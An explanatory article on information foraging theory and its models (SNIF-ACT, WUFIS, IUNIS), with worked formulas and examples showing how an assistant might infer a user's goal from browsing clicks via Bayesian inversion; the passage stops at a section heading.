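# Information foraging models and the inference of what AI assistant users want

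## What is information foraging, and why might it reveal what a user wants?

According to information foraging theory, people adapt how they search to gain as much valuable information as they can for the time and effort they spend. Researchers have mostly used the theory to predict which links people will click and when they will give up on a website. It might also be used in reverse, to infer from people's clicks what they were looking for, which would be useful for AI assistants that can follow a user's browsing.

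Suppose a person opens three pages about tents and types nothing to the assistant in the browser. The assistant could compare prices from other shops or find a guide to mending a snapped pole. A price comparison wouldn't help someone who has a broken tent and doesn't intend to buy another, but the assistant has little evidence of what the person wants beyond the pages, their order and the time spent on each.

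Assistants already work with material of this kind. *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that the ChatGPT browser extension can compare information from a user's open tabs. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) described OpenAI's own example, in which the assistant goes through sofa listings in several tabs and picks out the best ones based on what it knows about the user. That feature needs a prompt, but *ITO* (Hu, Sumpter and colleagues, 2026) presented a browser tool that guesses what the user is doing from the browsing itself and groups the tabs to match, without being prompted.

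### From hummingbirds to documents

The theory takes its mathematics from biology. *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) traces the parent theory to two papers from 1966 and introduces it with a hummingbird at a flower. The bird gets nectar more and more slowly as it drains the flower, but flying to a fresh one takes time and energy. At some point the bird does better to leave. Charnov's 1973 model of that decision predicts that animals should stay longer at each patch of food when the next one is further away, and should leave sooner when the whole habitat is richer. Researchers at Oxford found both effects in birds feeding from artificial patches in aviaries. Pyke concludes that, over fifty years of work, the theory has done well at qualitative predictions like these but less well at predicting quantities.

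Pirolli and Card (1995), two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, applied the approach to people in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*. They replaced energy with the value of information, and flowers with clusters of documents. They compared a person searching a database to a wolf hunting prey, and a person who sets up a filter and waits for relevant items to a spider in its web. Their worked examples came from Scatter/Gather, an experimental browser that sorted a very large document collection into clusters and showed a short summary of each. They thought people were more likely to satisfice, taking the first option that is good enough, than to compute an optimum. They treated the optimum as a description of what a well-adapted searcher could achieve.

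Biologists can start by assuming what an animal is after, which gives them an advantage over anyone who studies web users. Pyke calls the assumed quantity a "currency", a stand-in for evolutionary fitness. Net energy is a sensible currency for a hummingbird feeding on nectar, but a much poorer one for an animal that has to avoid predators while it eats. The biologist then tests the model against the animal's behaviour. Anyone who wants to infer a person's goal from their browsing has to assume the model is right instead, and treat the goal as the unknown.

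### Scent, patches and diet

Pirolli and Card's *Information foraging* (1999), the journal article that later work usually cites, divided the theory into models of scent, patches and diet. *Information Farming* (2026) still summarises the theory under the same three headings.

Information scent is a person's imperfect estimate, made from cues such as link text before opening a page, of how valuable the content will be and how much effort it will take to get. *SNIF-ACT* (Fu and Pirolli, 2007) gives the example of someone who wants to know about medical treatments for cancer and sees a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these words appears in the goal, but "patient" and "medical" often occur in the same texts, and a reader who has absorbed that pattern will expect the link to help. The same link would have little scent for someone looking for a tent. This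 dependence on the goal is the reason to hope that clicks carry information about goals.

A patch is a cluster of information, such as a website or a results page, that a person searches and then leaves. Card, Pirolli and colleagues (2001), in *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs*, describe patches on the Web as nested, with sites inside the Web and pages inside sites. The rule is to leave when the current patch yields less than the searcher could get on average by moving on, after accounting for travel. Hearst (2009), in *Models of the Information Seeking Process*, gives an example from Nielsen. When search engines were poor, it made sense to stay on a good site. After they improved in the late 1990s, it often made sense to visit many sites briefly. A short visit may therefore show that the page disappointed the user, or only that the next page was easy to reach.

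The diet model describes which items are worth pursuing. The forager ranks kinds of item by their value relative to handling time, then accepts them from the top down until adding the next kind would lower the overall rate of gain. So if you have better things to do than read junk mail, to use Pirolli and Card's example, you should ignore it however much of it arrives. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, pictured the user as an "information predator" and tested the diet model on records of people using Scatter/Gather. The model correctly predicted that they would select more clusters when the query was easier, and its predicted number was within about 25% of the number they selected, a respectable result for what Pirolli called a coarse model. However, the experimenters had told the participants what to look for.

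### Running a model backwards

A forward model uses scent to predict behaviour from a goal, including clicks, returns to earlier pages and departures. Given a page of links and a person who wants a cheap tent, it might predict that they will probably open the shop listing, may open the review and will hardly ever open the thread about broken poles. Goal inference works backwards, from observed behaviour to the goal that probably produced it. In *Using Information Scent to Model User Information Needs and Actions on the Web* (2001), Chi, Pirolli and colleagues asked both how to predict a person's path from their need and how to infer the need from the path. They already had in mind a system somewhat like an assistant, which would work out the goal from a series of visits and adapt the site to suit.

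Inferring a user's goal from their clicks takes more than a good model for predicting clicks from goals, because many goals can lead to the same click. It also takes Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. You start with an estimate of how common each goal is, use the model to work out how probable the observed clicks would be under each goal, and shift belief towards the goals that made them more probable.

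An action is evidence of a person's goal when it is more likely under one goal than another. If the person in the tent case opens a manufacturer's product page, they might be a buyer, or an owner who needs the diameter of a pole. The click barely helps to tell the two apart, so if many more people shop for tents than mend them, shopping remains the better guess. Now suppose the person scrolls past two discount offers and opens a page of spare parts. That would be strange for a buyer but ordinary for an owner with a broken pole, so repair should now seem more likely. The ignored offers are part of the evidence, and a list of visited pages would leave them out.

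A model that gives the probability of each behaviour under each possible goal is a generative model, and it can be inverted to infer the goal from the behaviour. Researchers in cognitive science and robotics use this approach in inverse planning, treating a person's actions as the output of a planner with limited rationality and inferring the intention behind them. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) starts with an estimate for each goal and a forward model of planning, then inverts the model. The forward model need not come from foraging theory. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a set of beliefs. A foraging model is therefore worth using only if it describes searchers better than these alternatives do.

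*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points to a limit of the Bayesian methods, which typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. In the tent case, if the assistant's list contains only "buy" and "repair" but the person is writing a school essay on the history of camping, Bayes' rule will split all the probability between two wrong answers.

### What "what the user wants" can mean

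In the tent case, "wants" could refer to three things. The person's information need is what they are trying to find out in the current search, such as the price of these three tents or how to splint a pole. Their task goal is the outcome they want the information for, perhaps having somewhere dry to sleep next weekend. A standing preference holds across tasks; this person might generally prefer to mend things rather than replace them, or might refuse to buy from a certain retailer.

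Two people can look for the same information for different reasons. Both may need the price of a tent, one to buy it and the other to file an insurance claim for a stolen one. In their 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card assumed that people usually forage for information in the service of some other task, such as choosing a graduate school or planning for retirement, and that nobody can judge a document's value apart from that task. In their studies, however, the instructions made value equal to the number of relevant documents a person collected, a reasonable simplification that left the larger task out of the calculation. Fu and Pirolli likewise gave their model an information goal that stays the same from the first page to the last.

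Even the information need may not stay the same for that long. Hearst reviews observational studies in which people's needs changed as they read, a pattern that Bates named "berry-picking" in 1989. The owner of the broken tent may look up the price of a new pole on the second page and be shopping for a new tent by the third.

A click is more direct evidence of a user's information need than of their task goal or standing preferences, because a link's scent depends on that need. Inferring the task goal takes a further step, and the facts required (the date of the trip, the insurance claim) are often outside the browser. A standing preference will appear, if at all, as a pattern over many tasks. A method could therefore infer information needs very well without giving an assistant enough information to decide what to do.

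Designers of current systems make these distinctions differently. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop assistant called Coco that notes the user's likely immediate goal as it processes each batch of screenshots. It separately stores longer-term statements about the user and revises them as evidence comes in. It produces those statements using a method from *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), which aimed to learn about a person from any interaction with their computer. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, use "intent" for both long-term aims and passing motives.

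### The case for trying it

A foraging model needs to learn very little from the user. Fu and Pirolli used large collections of text to estimate how strongly words are associated, so their model's scent calculation wasn't fitted to the people whose clicks it predicts. They set a few other parameters by hand, including how quickly attention fades as a link gets longer. They left choice noise, which sets how often a person picks a link other than the one with the strongest scent, at the usual default for models of that family. The model can therefore make a prediction about a new user from the first click, when an assistant that relies on personal history has no data to use.

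The model also includes the time and effort of searching, so it allows for other reasons why a person left a page unopened. The page may have been three clicks away, or the person may have already found something good enough, like a shopper who buys the first acceptable tent without considering the other forty. An assistant that ignored time and effort might wrongly infer that the person did not want any of the unopened pages.

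The theory also has a psychological rationale. Fu and Pirolli use rational analysis, a method in which researchers consider what problem the environment poses, why a given strategy would be a good solution, and how the mind could carry it out. A table of correlations between clicks may stop being useful when a website is redesigned. If people follow strong scent because it generally works, they should keep doing so on the new site, and the model should carry over, but only tests on new sites can show whether it does. The theory's vocabulary has carried over well. *Beyond the Click* (2026) turns its concepts into six labels for people's actions in web search, technical question-and-answer sites and film recommendation, though labelling an action is much easier than predicting one.

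Finally, the user does not have to say anything. Shao and colleagues argue that assistants which wait for instructions mostly benefit people who already know when and how to ask for help. Hu and colleagues cite earlier findings that users grow frustrated with a system that constantly asks for corrections, and may end up ignoring it. Their tool makes some use of how people move between pages. Rapid switching between two pages, for instance, may suggest a comparison, which would favour the price table in the tent case. But the tool relies first on page titles and addresses, and uses behaviour only when those fall short, so its success is only weak evidence for a theory of foraging.

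Card and colleagues, who studied information foraging, pointed out that click records, however plentiful, don't show what a person is thinking between clicks. To find out, they tracked their participants' eyes and asked them to think aloud.

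## How does a foraging model get from a goal to clicks?

SNIF-ACT, a program that Fu and Pirolli described in 2007, simulates a user who has a goal, looks at the links on a page, and then clicks, reads on or gives up. The name stands for Scent-based Navigation and Information Foraging in the ACT architecture. That architecture, ACT-R, is a general computer model of human thinking that combines a store of facts with a set of if-then rules. Under one of SNIF-ACT's rules, the simulated user looks at a link if the page has one they haven't looked at yet. Often several rules fit the situation, so the program gives each a score, called its utility, and picks one partly by chance.

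The model has two versions, which measure scent in the same way. In version 1.0, which Fu and Pirolli tuned on the detailed recordings made by Card and colleagues, the simulated user reads every link before choosing. In version 2.0, it reads down the page and can stop early.

### Scoring a link

Suppose the owner of the broken tent has the goal "mend tent" and sees a link labelled "spare poles". There are four pairs of words to consider: spare and mend, spare and tent, poles and mend, poles and tent. The program looks up how strongly the words in each pair are associated, multiplies that by the attention the link word gets, and adds up the results:

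IS(G, L) = Σ<sub>i in G</sub> ( B<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j in L</sub> W<sub>j</sub> S<sub>ji</sub> )

Here IS(G, L) is the information scent of link L for goal G, S<sub>ji</sub> is the association between link word j and goal word i, and W<sub>j</sub> is the attention paid to link word j. B<sub>i</sub> reflects how common goal word i is in general. Fu and Pirolli set it to zero because the goal stays the same throughout a task, so B<sub>i</sub> would add the same amount to every link.

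The associations are very close to a standard measure called pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur near each other in a large collection of text with how often they would do so by chance:

S<sub>ji</sub> ≈ log [ P(i and j together) / ( P(i) × P(j) ) ]

The association between "tent" and "poles" is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and log 8, or about 2.1, if they appear together eight times as often. Version 1.0 took its word counts from a document collection called Tipster, and version 2.0 took them from a stored sample of web pages. Both queried the Web about words missing from their collection. When a link contains one of the goal words, the program uses a value based on how common that word is, which makes scent especially sensitive to exact matches. The program ignores words such as "the" and "a".

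Because the terms in the sum are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the simulated user is in effect applying Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the unseen page is to contain what the user wants, given the words on the link. An assistant would instead have to infer the goal, which the simulated user already knows.

Each additional word in a link gets less attention, with a weight of W<sub>j</sub> = W e<sup>−dn</sup>, where W = 0.1 and d = 0.2. Fu and Pirolli define n as the number of words in the link, but they also describe total attention as levelling off after about 20 words, which happens only if n is each word's position. On that reading, the first word gets about six times the attention of the tenth, and the first five words get 63% of the total attention for an infinitely long link. A web designer therefore can't raise a link's scent indefinitely by adding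 words.

Grammar does not affect the sum. A link reading "tents we no longer repair" would score well for someone who wants a tent repaired, because the words often occur together in ordinary text. Most links will also have similar scents for goals that share most of their words, such as buying tent poles and selling them.

Fu and Pirolli modeled scent first because a small change in the quality of link text may change how search time grows with a page's distance from the starting page. If the links are clear enough for people to choose correctly every time, the time needed to find a page grows in proportion to that distance, but if people take even a few wrong turns at each page, it grows exponentially.

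### Choosing among links

Even a user who follows scent won't always click the strongest link. SNIF-ACT 1.0 turns scents into probabilities with this rule, in which the sum runs over all the links under consideration:

P(click link n) = exp(IS(n)/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(IS(j)/τ)

The rule comes from economics, where McFadden used it in 1974 to model choices between options such as products. Each link's value to the user is its scent plus a random error, and the user clicks whichever link has the highest value at that moment. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, the click probabilities follow this rule exactly.

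Choice noise, τ, sets how large the errors are. Suppose a page has ten links, with scents of 10, 8, 6 and 4 for the first four and 2 for each of the other six. The best link gets 86% of the clicks when τ = 1, 98% when τ = 0.5, and about a third when τ = 4. As τ approaches zero, the simulated user always takes the strongest link. As τ grows very large, every link becomes equally likely to be chosen.

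Fu and Pirolli used τ = 1 throughout, but the effect of that value depends on the scale on which scent is measured. They expected real scents to lie between 0 and 200. On that scale, a lead of only 5 points makes one link about 148 times as likely to be clicked as another. With the same τ, the model on the ten-link page sometimes clicks a link other than the one with the highest scent, but it would almost never do so on a page where scents differed by dozens of points.

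A link's chance of being clicked also depends on the other links on the page. With τ = 1, a link with a scent of 4 gets 88% of the clicks if its only competitor has a scent of 2. With twenty such competitors, it gets 27%. So you can infer little from a click on a weak link unless you know what else was on the page.

Under this rule, the odds between any two links depend only on the difference in their scents, so a third link takes clicks from both in proportion to their existing shares. Suppose a site's page links to one repair guide and one tent shop, and the site then adds a second guide nearly identical to the first. The rule predicts that the new guide will take clicks from the shop as well as from the old guide. I would be surprised if real users behaved that way, since someone who wanted the shop has no reason to change their mind.

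### When to leave a page

For decisions to leave, version 1.0 uses the patch-leaving rule from biology. In the January 2007 manuscript of their paper, Fu and Pirolli take its exact form from McNamara's 1982 model of animals feeding in patches. Let U(x) be the value the forager can still expect from the current patch x, t the time it would take to collect it, and R<sub>m</sub> the forager's average gain per unit of time over the long run. The forager should leave when

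U(x) / t < R<sub>m</sub>

Suppose a camping website has 6 units of useful information left for the tent owner, and finding them would take 3 minutes, a rate of 2 units per minute. If the owner usually gets 2.5 units per minute on the Web, they should leave the site, even though it still has useful information.

The rule assumes that the forager knows all these quantities, which Fu and Pirolli call a strong assumption. People arriving at a website don't know how much useful information it has left. A more realistic forager would have to estimate the site's prospects from the links read so far and the long-run average from earlier pages, which is roughly how version 2.0 works.

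### Reading down the page

In version 2.0 the simulated user reads links in order, from left to right and top to bottom. After each link there are three options: read the next link, click the best link seen so far, or go back to the previous page. Fu and Pirolli update the utility of each option as follows:

- Read on: U(n+1) = ( U(n) + IS(link) ) / ( 1 + N(n) )
- Click: U(n+1) = ( U(n) + IS(best link) ) / ( 1 + k + N(n) )
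- Go back: U(n+1) = MIS(previous pages) − MIS(links 1 to n) − GoBackCost

U(n) is the option's utility before the update, N(n) is the number of links read on this page, and MIS is mean information scent. Both k and GoBackCost equal 5. The program then applies the same choice rule as before to the three utilities, with τ = 1, and draws one option at random according to the resulting probabilities.

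The first two formulas come from a Bayesian analysis in which the user treats each link as evidence about whether the target can be found from this page. The denominators grow with every link, so older links count for less and less. The constant k keeps the utility of clicking low at first but also makes it decline more slowly than the utility of reading on. Fu and Pirolli describe k as a free parameter used to fit the data, so the timing of clicks in version 2.0 is partly tuned to observed behaviour.

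The third formula replaces the biologist's long-run average with the average scent of earlier pages. Going back becomes attractive when the current page's scent is weaker than that average by enough to outweigh the effort of going back.

Fu and Pirolli illustrate the equations with the ten-link page used above, where scent falls from 10 to 2 over the first five links and then stays at 2. Earlier pages had a mean scent of 10, and the utilities of reading on and clicking start at zero. The first link has a scent of 10, so the utility of reading on is (0 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5, and the utility of clicking is (0 + 10) / (1 + 5 + 1) = 1.43. Going back has a utility of 10 − 10 − 5 = −5. Carrying on down the page gives these values:

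| Links read | Scent of latest link | Utility: read on | Utility: click | Utility: go back | Chance: read on | Chance: click | Chance: go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 1.43 | −5.00 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 4.33 | 1.43 | −4.00 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.58 | 1.27 | −3.00 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.32 | 1.13 | −2.00 | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.01 | −1.00 | 36% | 57% | 8% |
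| 6 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.92 | −0.33 | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 25% | 42% | 32% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 21% | 33% | 46% |

The results match the two turning points in the paper. Clicking becomes more likely than reading on after the first four links, and going back becomes the most likely option after the first eight. Under the paper's equations, the first turning point occurs because the utility of reading on falls much faster than the utility of clicking, which falls from 1.43 to 0.67. Fu and Pirolli mistakenly write that the utility of clicking increases as the user reads more links.

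The chances in each row apply only to simulated users who reach that row, and few reach the later ones. About 59% have clicked by the time they have read four links. Only about three in a thousand read the ninth, where going back becomes more likely than clicking. Overall, about 92% click the first link and 8% go back. Most of those who go back do so after the fifth or sixth link, when clicking is still more likely.

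Satisficing does no harm on this page because the best link comes first. Reversing the order puts the six weak links first and the link with a scent of 10 last. After just one link with a scent of 2, going back then has a utility of 10 − 2 − 5 = 3, compared with 1 for reading on and 0.29 for clicking. About 94% of simulated users leave without clicking anything, and almost none reach the best link. Version 1.0 would still send 86% of clicks to that link, wherever it was on the page.

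In version 1.0, therefore, a user who doesn't click a link has read it and preferred something else, while in version 2.0 the user may never have seen it.

### Simulating a whole website

SNIF-ACT simulates one user at a time. Chi, Pirolli and colleagues had already built a simpler model, WUFIS (Web User Flow by Information Scent), that covers a whole site at once. They describe it in *Using Information Scent to Model User Information Needs and Actions*, along with IUNIS, an algorithm that infers users' needs from the paths they follow.

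WUFIS begins by recording which pages of the site link to which, and how often each word occurs on each page. It then weights the words using TF.IDF, a standard method from search engines. A word gets a high weight on a page if it occurs often there and rarely on the rest of the site. On a camping site, "tent" would get a very low weight because it is on nearly every page, while "ferrule" would get a high weight on the few pages that use it.

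The researcher enters the user's information need as a list of weighted keywords. For each link, WUFIS collects the cues a user could see, such as the words in the link and the text around it, and multiplies their weights by those of the matching keywords to get a similarity score. It then rescales the scores so that those for the links on each page add up to 1, and treats them as probabilities. These probabilities form the scent matrix S, a table with an entry for every possible move from one page to another.

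Unlike SNIF-ACT, WUFIS depends on words shared between a link and the user's need. A link labeled "apparel" scores zero for a need that mentions only "clothes", which may be why the needs that Chi and colleagues entered for shopping sites listed "clothes", "clothing" and "apparel" together. When a link scores zero, often because it is a picture, WUFIS uses the words on the destination page instead, which gives the simulated user information that a real user wouldn't have until after the click.

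Next, the program releases simulated users onto the site:

A(t) = α S A(t−1) + E

A(t) lists how many users are on each page at step t, E adds the users who arrive at the entry page, and α is the share of users who continue at each step. In an example from Chi and colleagues, every user starts on the same page of a seven-page site. One multiplication by S moves half of them to one page and a quarter to each of two others. Further multiplications spread them through the site, and the final numbers show where people with this need are likely to end up.

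The share of users who continue can be constant, or it can vary with the number of steps according to the "Law of Surfing", a pattern in how many clicks people make before they stop. The law models the value of successive pages as a random walk, regardless of their content. In WUFIS, therefore, whether users leave need not depend on how good the current page is.

WUFIS also lacks choice noise. It divides clicks in proportion to the scores, so two links scoring 10 and 8 would get 56% and 44%, whereas SNIF-ACT's choice rule with τ = 1 would give them 88% and 12%. Bloodhound, a later system from the same line of work, kept the page-by-page matrix but filled it using SNIF-ACT's choice rule. As Fu and Pirolli note, Bloodhound doesn't include satisficing, so it is closer to version 1.0 than to 2.0. In all these matrices, a user's next move depends only on the current page and the need, so it doesn't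 matter whether the previous three pages were excellent or useless.

### Two rival models

Fu and Pirolli compare SNIF-ACT with two other models of the same period, CoLiDeS and MESA.

CoLiDeS, by Kitajima, Blackmon and Polson, grew out of a theory of how people understand text. Its simulated user first divides the page into regions, such as a menu or a block of links under a heading, then picks the region that best fits the goal, and then compares the links inside it. CoLiDeS also has a richer measure of scent, which combines similarity of meaning, estimated from which words appear in the same documents, with exact matches, how familiar a word is, how common it is overall, and how often the user has met it in this session.

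The difference matters on pages with headings. Blackmon and colleagues found that when one heading had a strong scent, people concentrated on the links beneath it and ignored the rest of the page. SNIF-ACT can't predict this because it doesn't account for layout. If the tent owner misses the repair guide because it sits under "Gift ideas", CoLiDeS can explain why, while SNIF-ACT 2.0 can explain the miss only by how far down the page the link was.

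MESA, by Miller and Remington, estimates how long people take to find things on sites arranged as a tree. Its simulated user reads links in order and clicks the first one whose relevance exceeds a threshold. If no link qualifies, the user may scan the page again with a lower threshold before going back. MESA's user satisfices more literally than SNIF-ACT's. On the upside-down page, with a threshold of 5, MESA's user would pass seven weak links, click the one with a scent of 6, and never see the links with scents of 8 and 10. Most of SNIF-ACT 2.0's simulated users would have left after the first link.

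MESA requires more work from the researcher, who has to describe the site's structure by hand and collect people's ratings of how relevant each link is. SNIF-ACT works on real pages and calculates relevance itself, which makes it better suited to pages nobody has rated.

### What the models take as given

All four models start from a goal that the researcher supplies. SNIF-ACT takes it from the words of the task description, WUFIS from a list of keywords, and CoLiDeS from a stated task. MESA's goal is implicit in the relevance ratings, since people have to rate a link's relevance to something. In one task that Fu and Pirolli simulated, people were told that they had just redecorated their den, wanted something for the walls, and had to find a set of four posters from the film *Antz*. SNIF-ACT treats a goal as a set of words. It can't separately represent the reason for wanting the posters,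 or represent that a different poster might have done just as well.

The goal also has to stay fixed. Setting B<sub>i</sub> to zero depends on this, and so does comparing the scent of the current page with that of earlier pages.

The researcher must also know what was on each page, including the links nobody clicked, because the choice rule divides by the scent of all the links. This was already a problem in 2007. Fu and Pirolli had data from several websites but simulated only two, because they couldn't reconstruct pages that the other sites had generated on the fly.

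The models don't cover some behaviour. SNIF-ACT doesn't predict which site a person will visit first, so Fu and Pirolli set the program to match each person's choice. In the recordings they used for version 1.0, clicking links and leaving sites made up 72% of 189 actions. They excluded the rest, such as typing an address or opening a bookmark, because these depended more on what people already knew than on what was on the screen.

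SNIF-ACT uses the same word associations for every user, although a mountaineer and a first-time camper will understand "ferrule" differently. Fu and Pirolli suggest calculating scent from separate collections of text for groups with different knowledge. They offer less guidance on vague goals, such as understanding a subject or finding out what others think of it. Their tests gave every participant a well-defined goal, and they left the question of how goals form as people read to later research.

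## How can the model be run backwards, from clicks to a goal?

IUNIS (Inferring User Need by Information Scent), the companion to WUFIS from Chi and colleagues, takes a user's path through a website and returns keywords that describe the user's need. It never uses scent, so it isn't a true inversion of WUFIS. A true inversion applies Bayes' rule to the click probabilities, which requires two inputs IUNIS doesn't use: a list of candidate goals and a record of the links the user could have clicked but didn't.

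### From a path to keywords

IUNIS starts with the pages a user visited, in order, and gives the most weight to the latest, assuming that people get closer to what they want as they go. It can also reduce the weight of pages that nearly everyone visits, such as a site's home page. It then spreads these weights through the site's links, so some pages the user never opened also receive weight. Finally, it multiplies each page's weight by the weights of the words on that page and adds up the results for each word. The words with the highest totals are the inferred need.

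Chi and colleagues work through an example on a site of seven pages. A user whose query is "Java API" visits "Sun home", "Java Home" and "Java API". The three pages get weights of 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09 (e, e² and e³), and every word has a weight of 1. "Java" appears on the last two pages, so it scores 7.39 + 20.09 = 27.48. "API" scores 20.09 and "Home" 10.11. At this point the two highest-scoring words are the ones in the user's query.

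The program then spreads the weights in rounds. In each round, it passes half of each page's weight to its neighbours and adds the original weights back in. The published numbers fit weight flowing backwards, from each page to the pages that link to it. "Java Home" therefore receives half of "Java API"'s 20.09 and ends the first round with 17.4.

| Keyword | No spreading | One round | Two rounds |
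|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 27.5 | 51.3 | 63.2 |
| API | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Home | 10.1 | 23.9 | 35.7 |
| Sun | 2.7 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Support | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

After one round, "Home" has overtaken "API", and a second round widens the gap. The "API" score stays the same because the Java API page has no outgoing links to carry weight back to it.

The example makes the method look slightly worse than it is. On a real site, TF.IDF would give "home" a low weight, and the adjustment for popular pages would reduce the weight of the home pages themselves. But the spreading still gives a page more weight for leading to pages the user visited, which depends on how the designer laid out the site. Heer and Chi later used the same page weights in *Identification of Web User Traffic Composition using Multi-Modal Clustering and Information Scent* to sort paths through a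 site by type of visitor, and treated the spreading as optional.

### Why IUNIS isn't an inversion

Chi and colleagues considered sending the weights back through the scent matrix that WUFIS uses. They rejected the idea because WUFIS computes that matrix for a particular need, so using it to infer the need would assume the answer. IUNIS instead uses the link structure, which records only which pages link to which. This avoids the circularity but ignores scent, so a link labelled "API" counts the same as one labelled "coffee".

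As a result, IUNIS can't learn from the links a user passed over. Judging from the numbers in the example, "Java Home" links to the API page, a support page and a page about Java coffee. The user chose the API page, which is evidence against wanting support or coffee, since someone who wanted either would probably have clicked elsewhere. Yet one round of spreading raises "Support" from 0 to 10.0 and "Coffee" from 0 to 3.7, because both pages link to pages on the user's path.

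IUNIS produces a weighted summary of the pages visited and their neighbours. Chi and colleagues say their central assumption is that the pages a user has seen approximate the kind of information the user is interested in, and they evaluated the keywords by asking judges how well the keywords described the pages. The summary needs only a server log and the site's text, and any word on the site can appear in it, so nobody has to list the possible goals in advance. But a score of 51.3 for "Java" isn't a probability, so an assistant can't use it to decide whether it is sure enough to act.

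### Inverting the choice rule

The way out of the circularity is to assume each candidate goal in turn, compute every link's scent for that goal, and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(G | clicks) ∝ P(G) × Π<sub>t</sub> P(click t | G, links on page t)

P(G) is the prior, the estimate of how common goal G is before any clicks, and Π means the probabilities of the successive clicks are multiplied together. Each probability comes from SNIF-ACT's choice rule, with scent computed for goal G. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1 over all the goals.

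Suppose the person with the tent pages is equally likely to want to buy a tent or repair one. They reach a page with three links: "Tents and spare parts", "How to fix a broken pole" and "A history of camping". With τ = 1, invented scents give these click probabilities:

| Link | Scent if buying | Scent if repairing | Chance of click if buying | Chance of click if repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
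| 1. Tents and spare parts | 3 | 2 | 84% | 26% |
| 2. How to fix a broken pole | 1 | 3 | 11% | 71% |
| 3. A history of camping | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

After the person clicks link 1, the probability that they want to buy is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.26), or about 0.76. Link 1 has a fairly strong scent for both goals, so most of the evidence comes from their not choosing link 2, which a person with a broken pole would probably have preferred.

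The inferred probability of each goal depends on how noisy people's choices are. With τ = 3, a buyer clicks link 1 only 53% of the time and a repairer 34%, so the same click gives "buy" a probability of about 0.61. A single click doesn't show which value of τ is right. An assistant that assumes people are more consistent than they are will be too confident in its conclusions.

The inferred goal depends even more on what the person saw. Suppose they never saw link 2, perhaps because it was off the bottom of the screen. With τ = 1 again, a buyer choosing between links 1 and 3 takes link 1 95% of the time, and a repairer 88% of the time. A click on link 1 now gives "buy" a probability of only about 0.52. IUNIS would return the same keywords in all three cases.

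The assistant usually won't know whether the person saw the link, but it can average over both possibilities. If there's an even chance that they read link 2, the probability of "buy" is about 0.61. SNIF-ACT 2.0 could provide an estimate of that chance, since it gives the probability that a simulated user stops before reaching each link.

Search engine researchers approach this problem with click models. One of them, the dynamic Bayesian network model described in *CLAX* (2025), gives each result two probabilities: that a user who sees it will click it, and that a user who clicks it will be satisfied and stop. It also tracks the chance that the user reads far enough to see each result. Suppose half of all users get as far as a result, and 60% of those who see it click it. If a user doesn't click it, there is a 29% chance that they saw it. The model assumes that anyone who sees a given result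 is equally likely to click it, whoever is searching. To infer goals, a designer would need a separate value for each goal, which scent provides.

The prior also matters. If nine visitors in ten are buyers, a click on the repair guide still leaves the probability of "buy" at 0.59. More clicks can overcome a prior like this, since each one multiplies the odds. The first click on link 1 favoured buying by about 3.3 to 1, which raised "buy" from even odds to 0.76. A second click of the same strength would raise it to 0.91.

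Multiplying the clicks together assumes that the goal stayed the same, and there is some evidence against this. In *Reactive Information Foraging*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2012) tested foraging-based recommendations with programmers, and the pattern of which ones proved useful suggested that goals changed rapidly and often. The usual fix is to let the goal change between clicks. If there's a 10% chance after each click that a buyer becomes a repairer, or the reverse, the 0.76 falls to 0.71 before the next click arrives, and old clicks gradually lose their influence. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) presented PFIS2, a foraging model that allows for changing goals, and used it to predict programmers' navigation over seven months, but PFIS2 is still a forward model.

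### Returns and departures

SNIF-ACT 2.0 also gives a probability for going back to an earlier page. Suppose the person follows link 1, and the first link they read on the new page has a scent of 6 for a buyer and 2 for a repairer. The earlier pages had a mean scent of 8 for both. Under Fu and Pirolli's equations, a buyer would go back at this point about 0.2% of the time and a repairer about 40%. If the person goes back, the probability of "buy" drops from 0.76 to about 0.02.

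That is far too much for one press of the back button to change the estimate. In the model, people go back only when a page disappoints them, but real shoppers also go back after a success, for instance when they have noted one price and want to see the next. An assistant that inverted the model unchanged would mistake a shopper comparing prices for someone with a broken pole. It would do better to add this second reason for going back and use the time spent on the page to judge which reason applies.

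Departures from a site raise a similar problem. SNIF-ACT 1.0's leaving rule is deterministic, so when it is inverted, a departure eliminates every goal for which the site was still worth searching. A single departure caused by a phone call could permanently rule out the true goal. The rule needs some noise before it can be inverted safely. Even then, a departure is mostly evidence against goals that the site served well, and does little to distinguish among the others. The record also looks much the same whether a person left satisfied or gave up.

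Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assumed that people plan only a few steps ahead and replan as they go. Under this assumption, heading down a dead end and coming back is only weak evidence against a person's true goal, because a short-sighted planner with that goal might have done the same. The method inferred goals accurately even from sequences of actions that included failure and backtracking. Similarly, when a person follows a misleading link on the Web and then goes back, the assistant should score the click by how the link looked beforehand and the return by what the page contained.

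### Where the candidate goals come from

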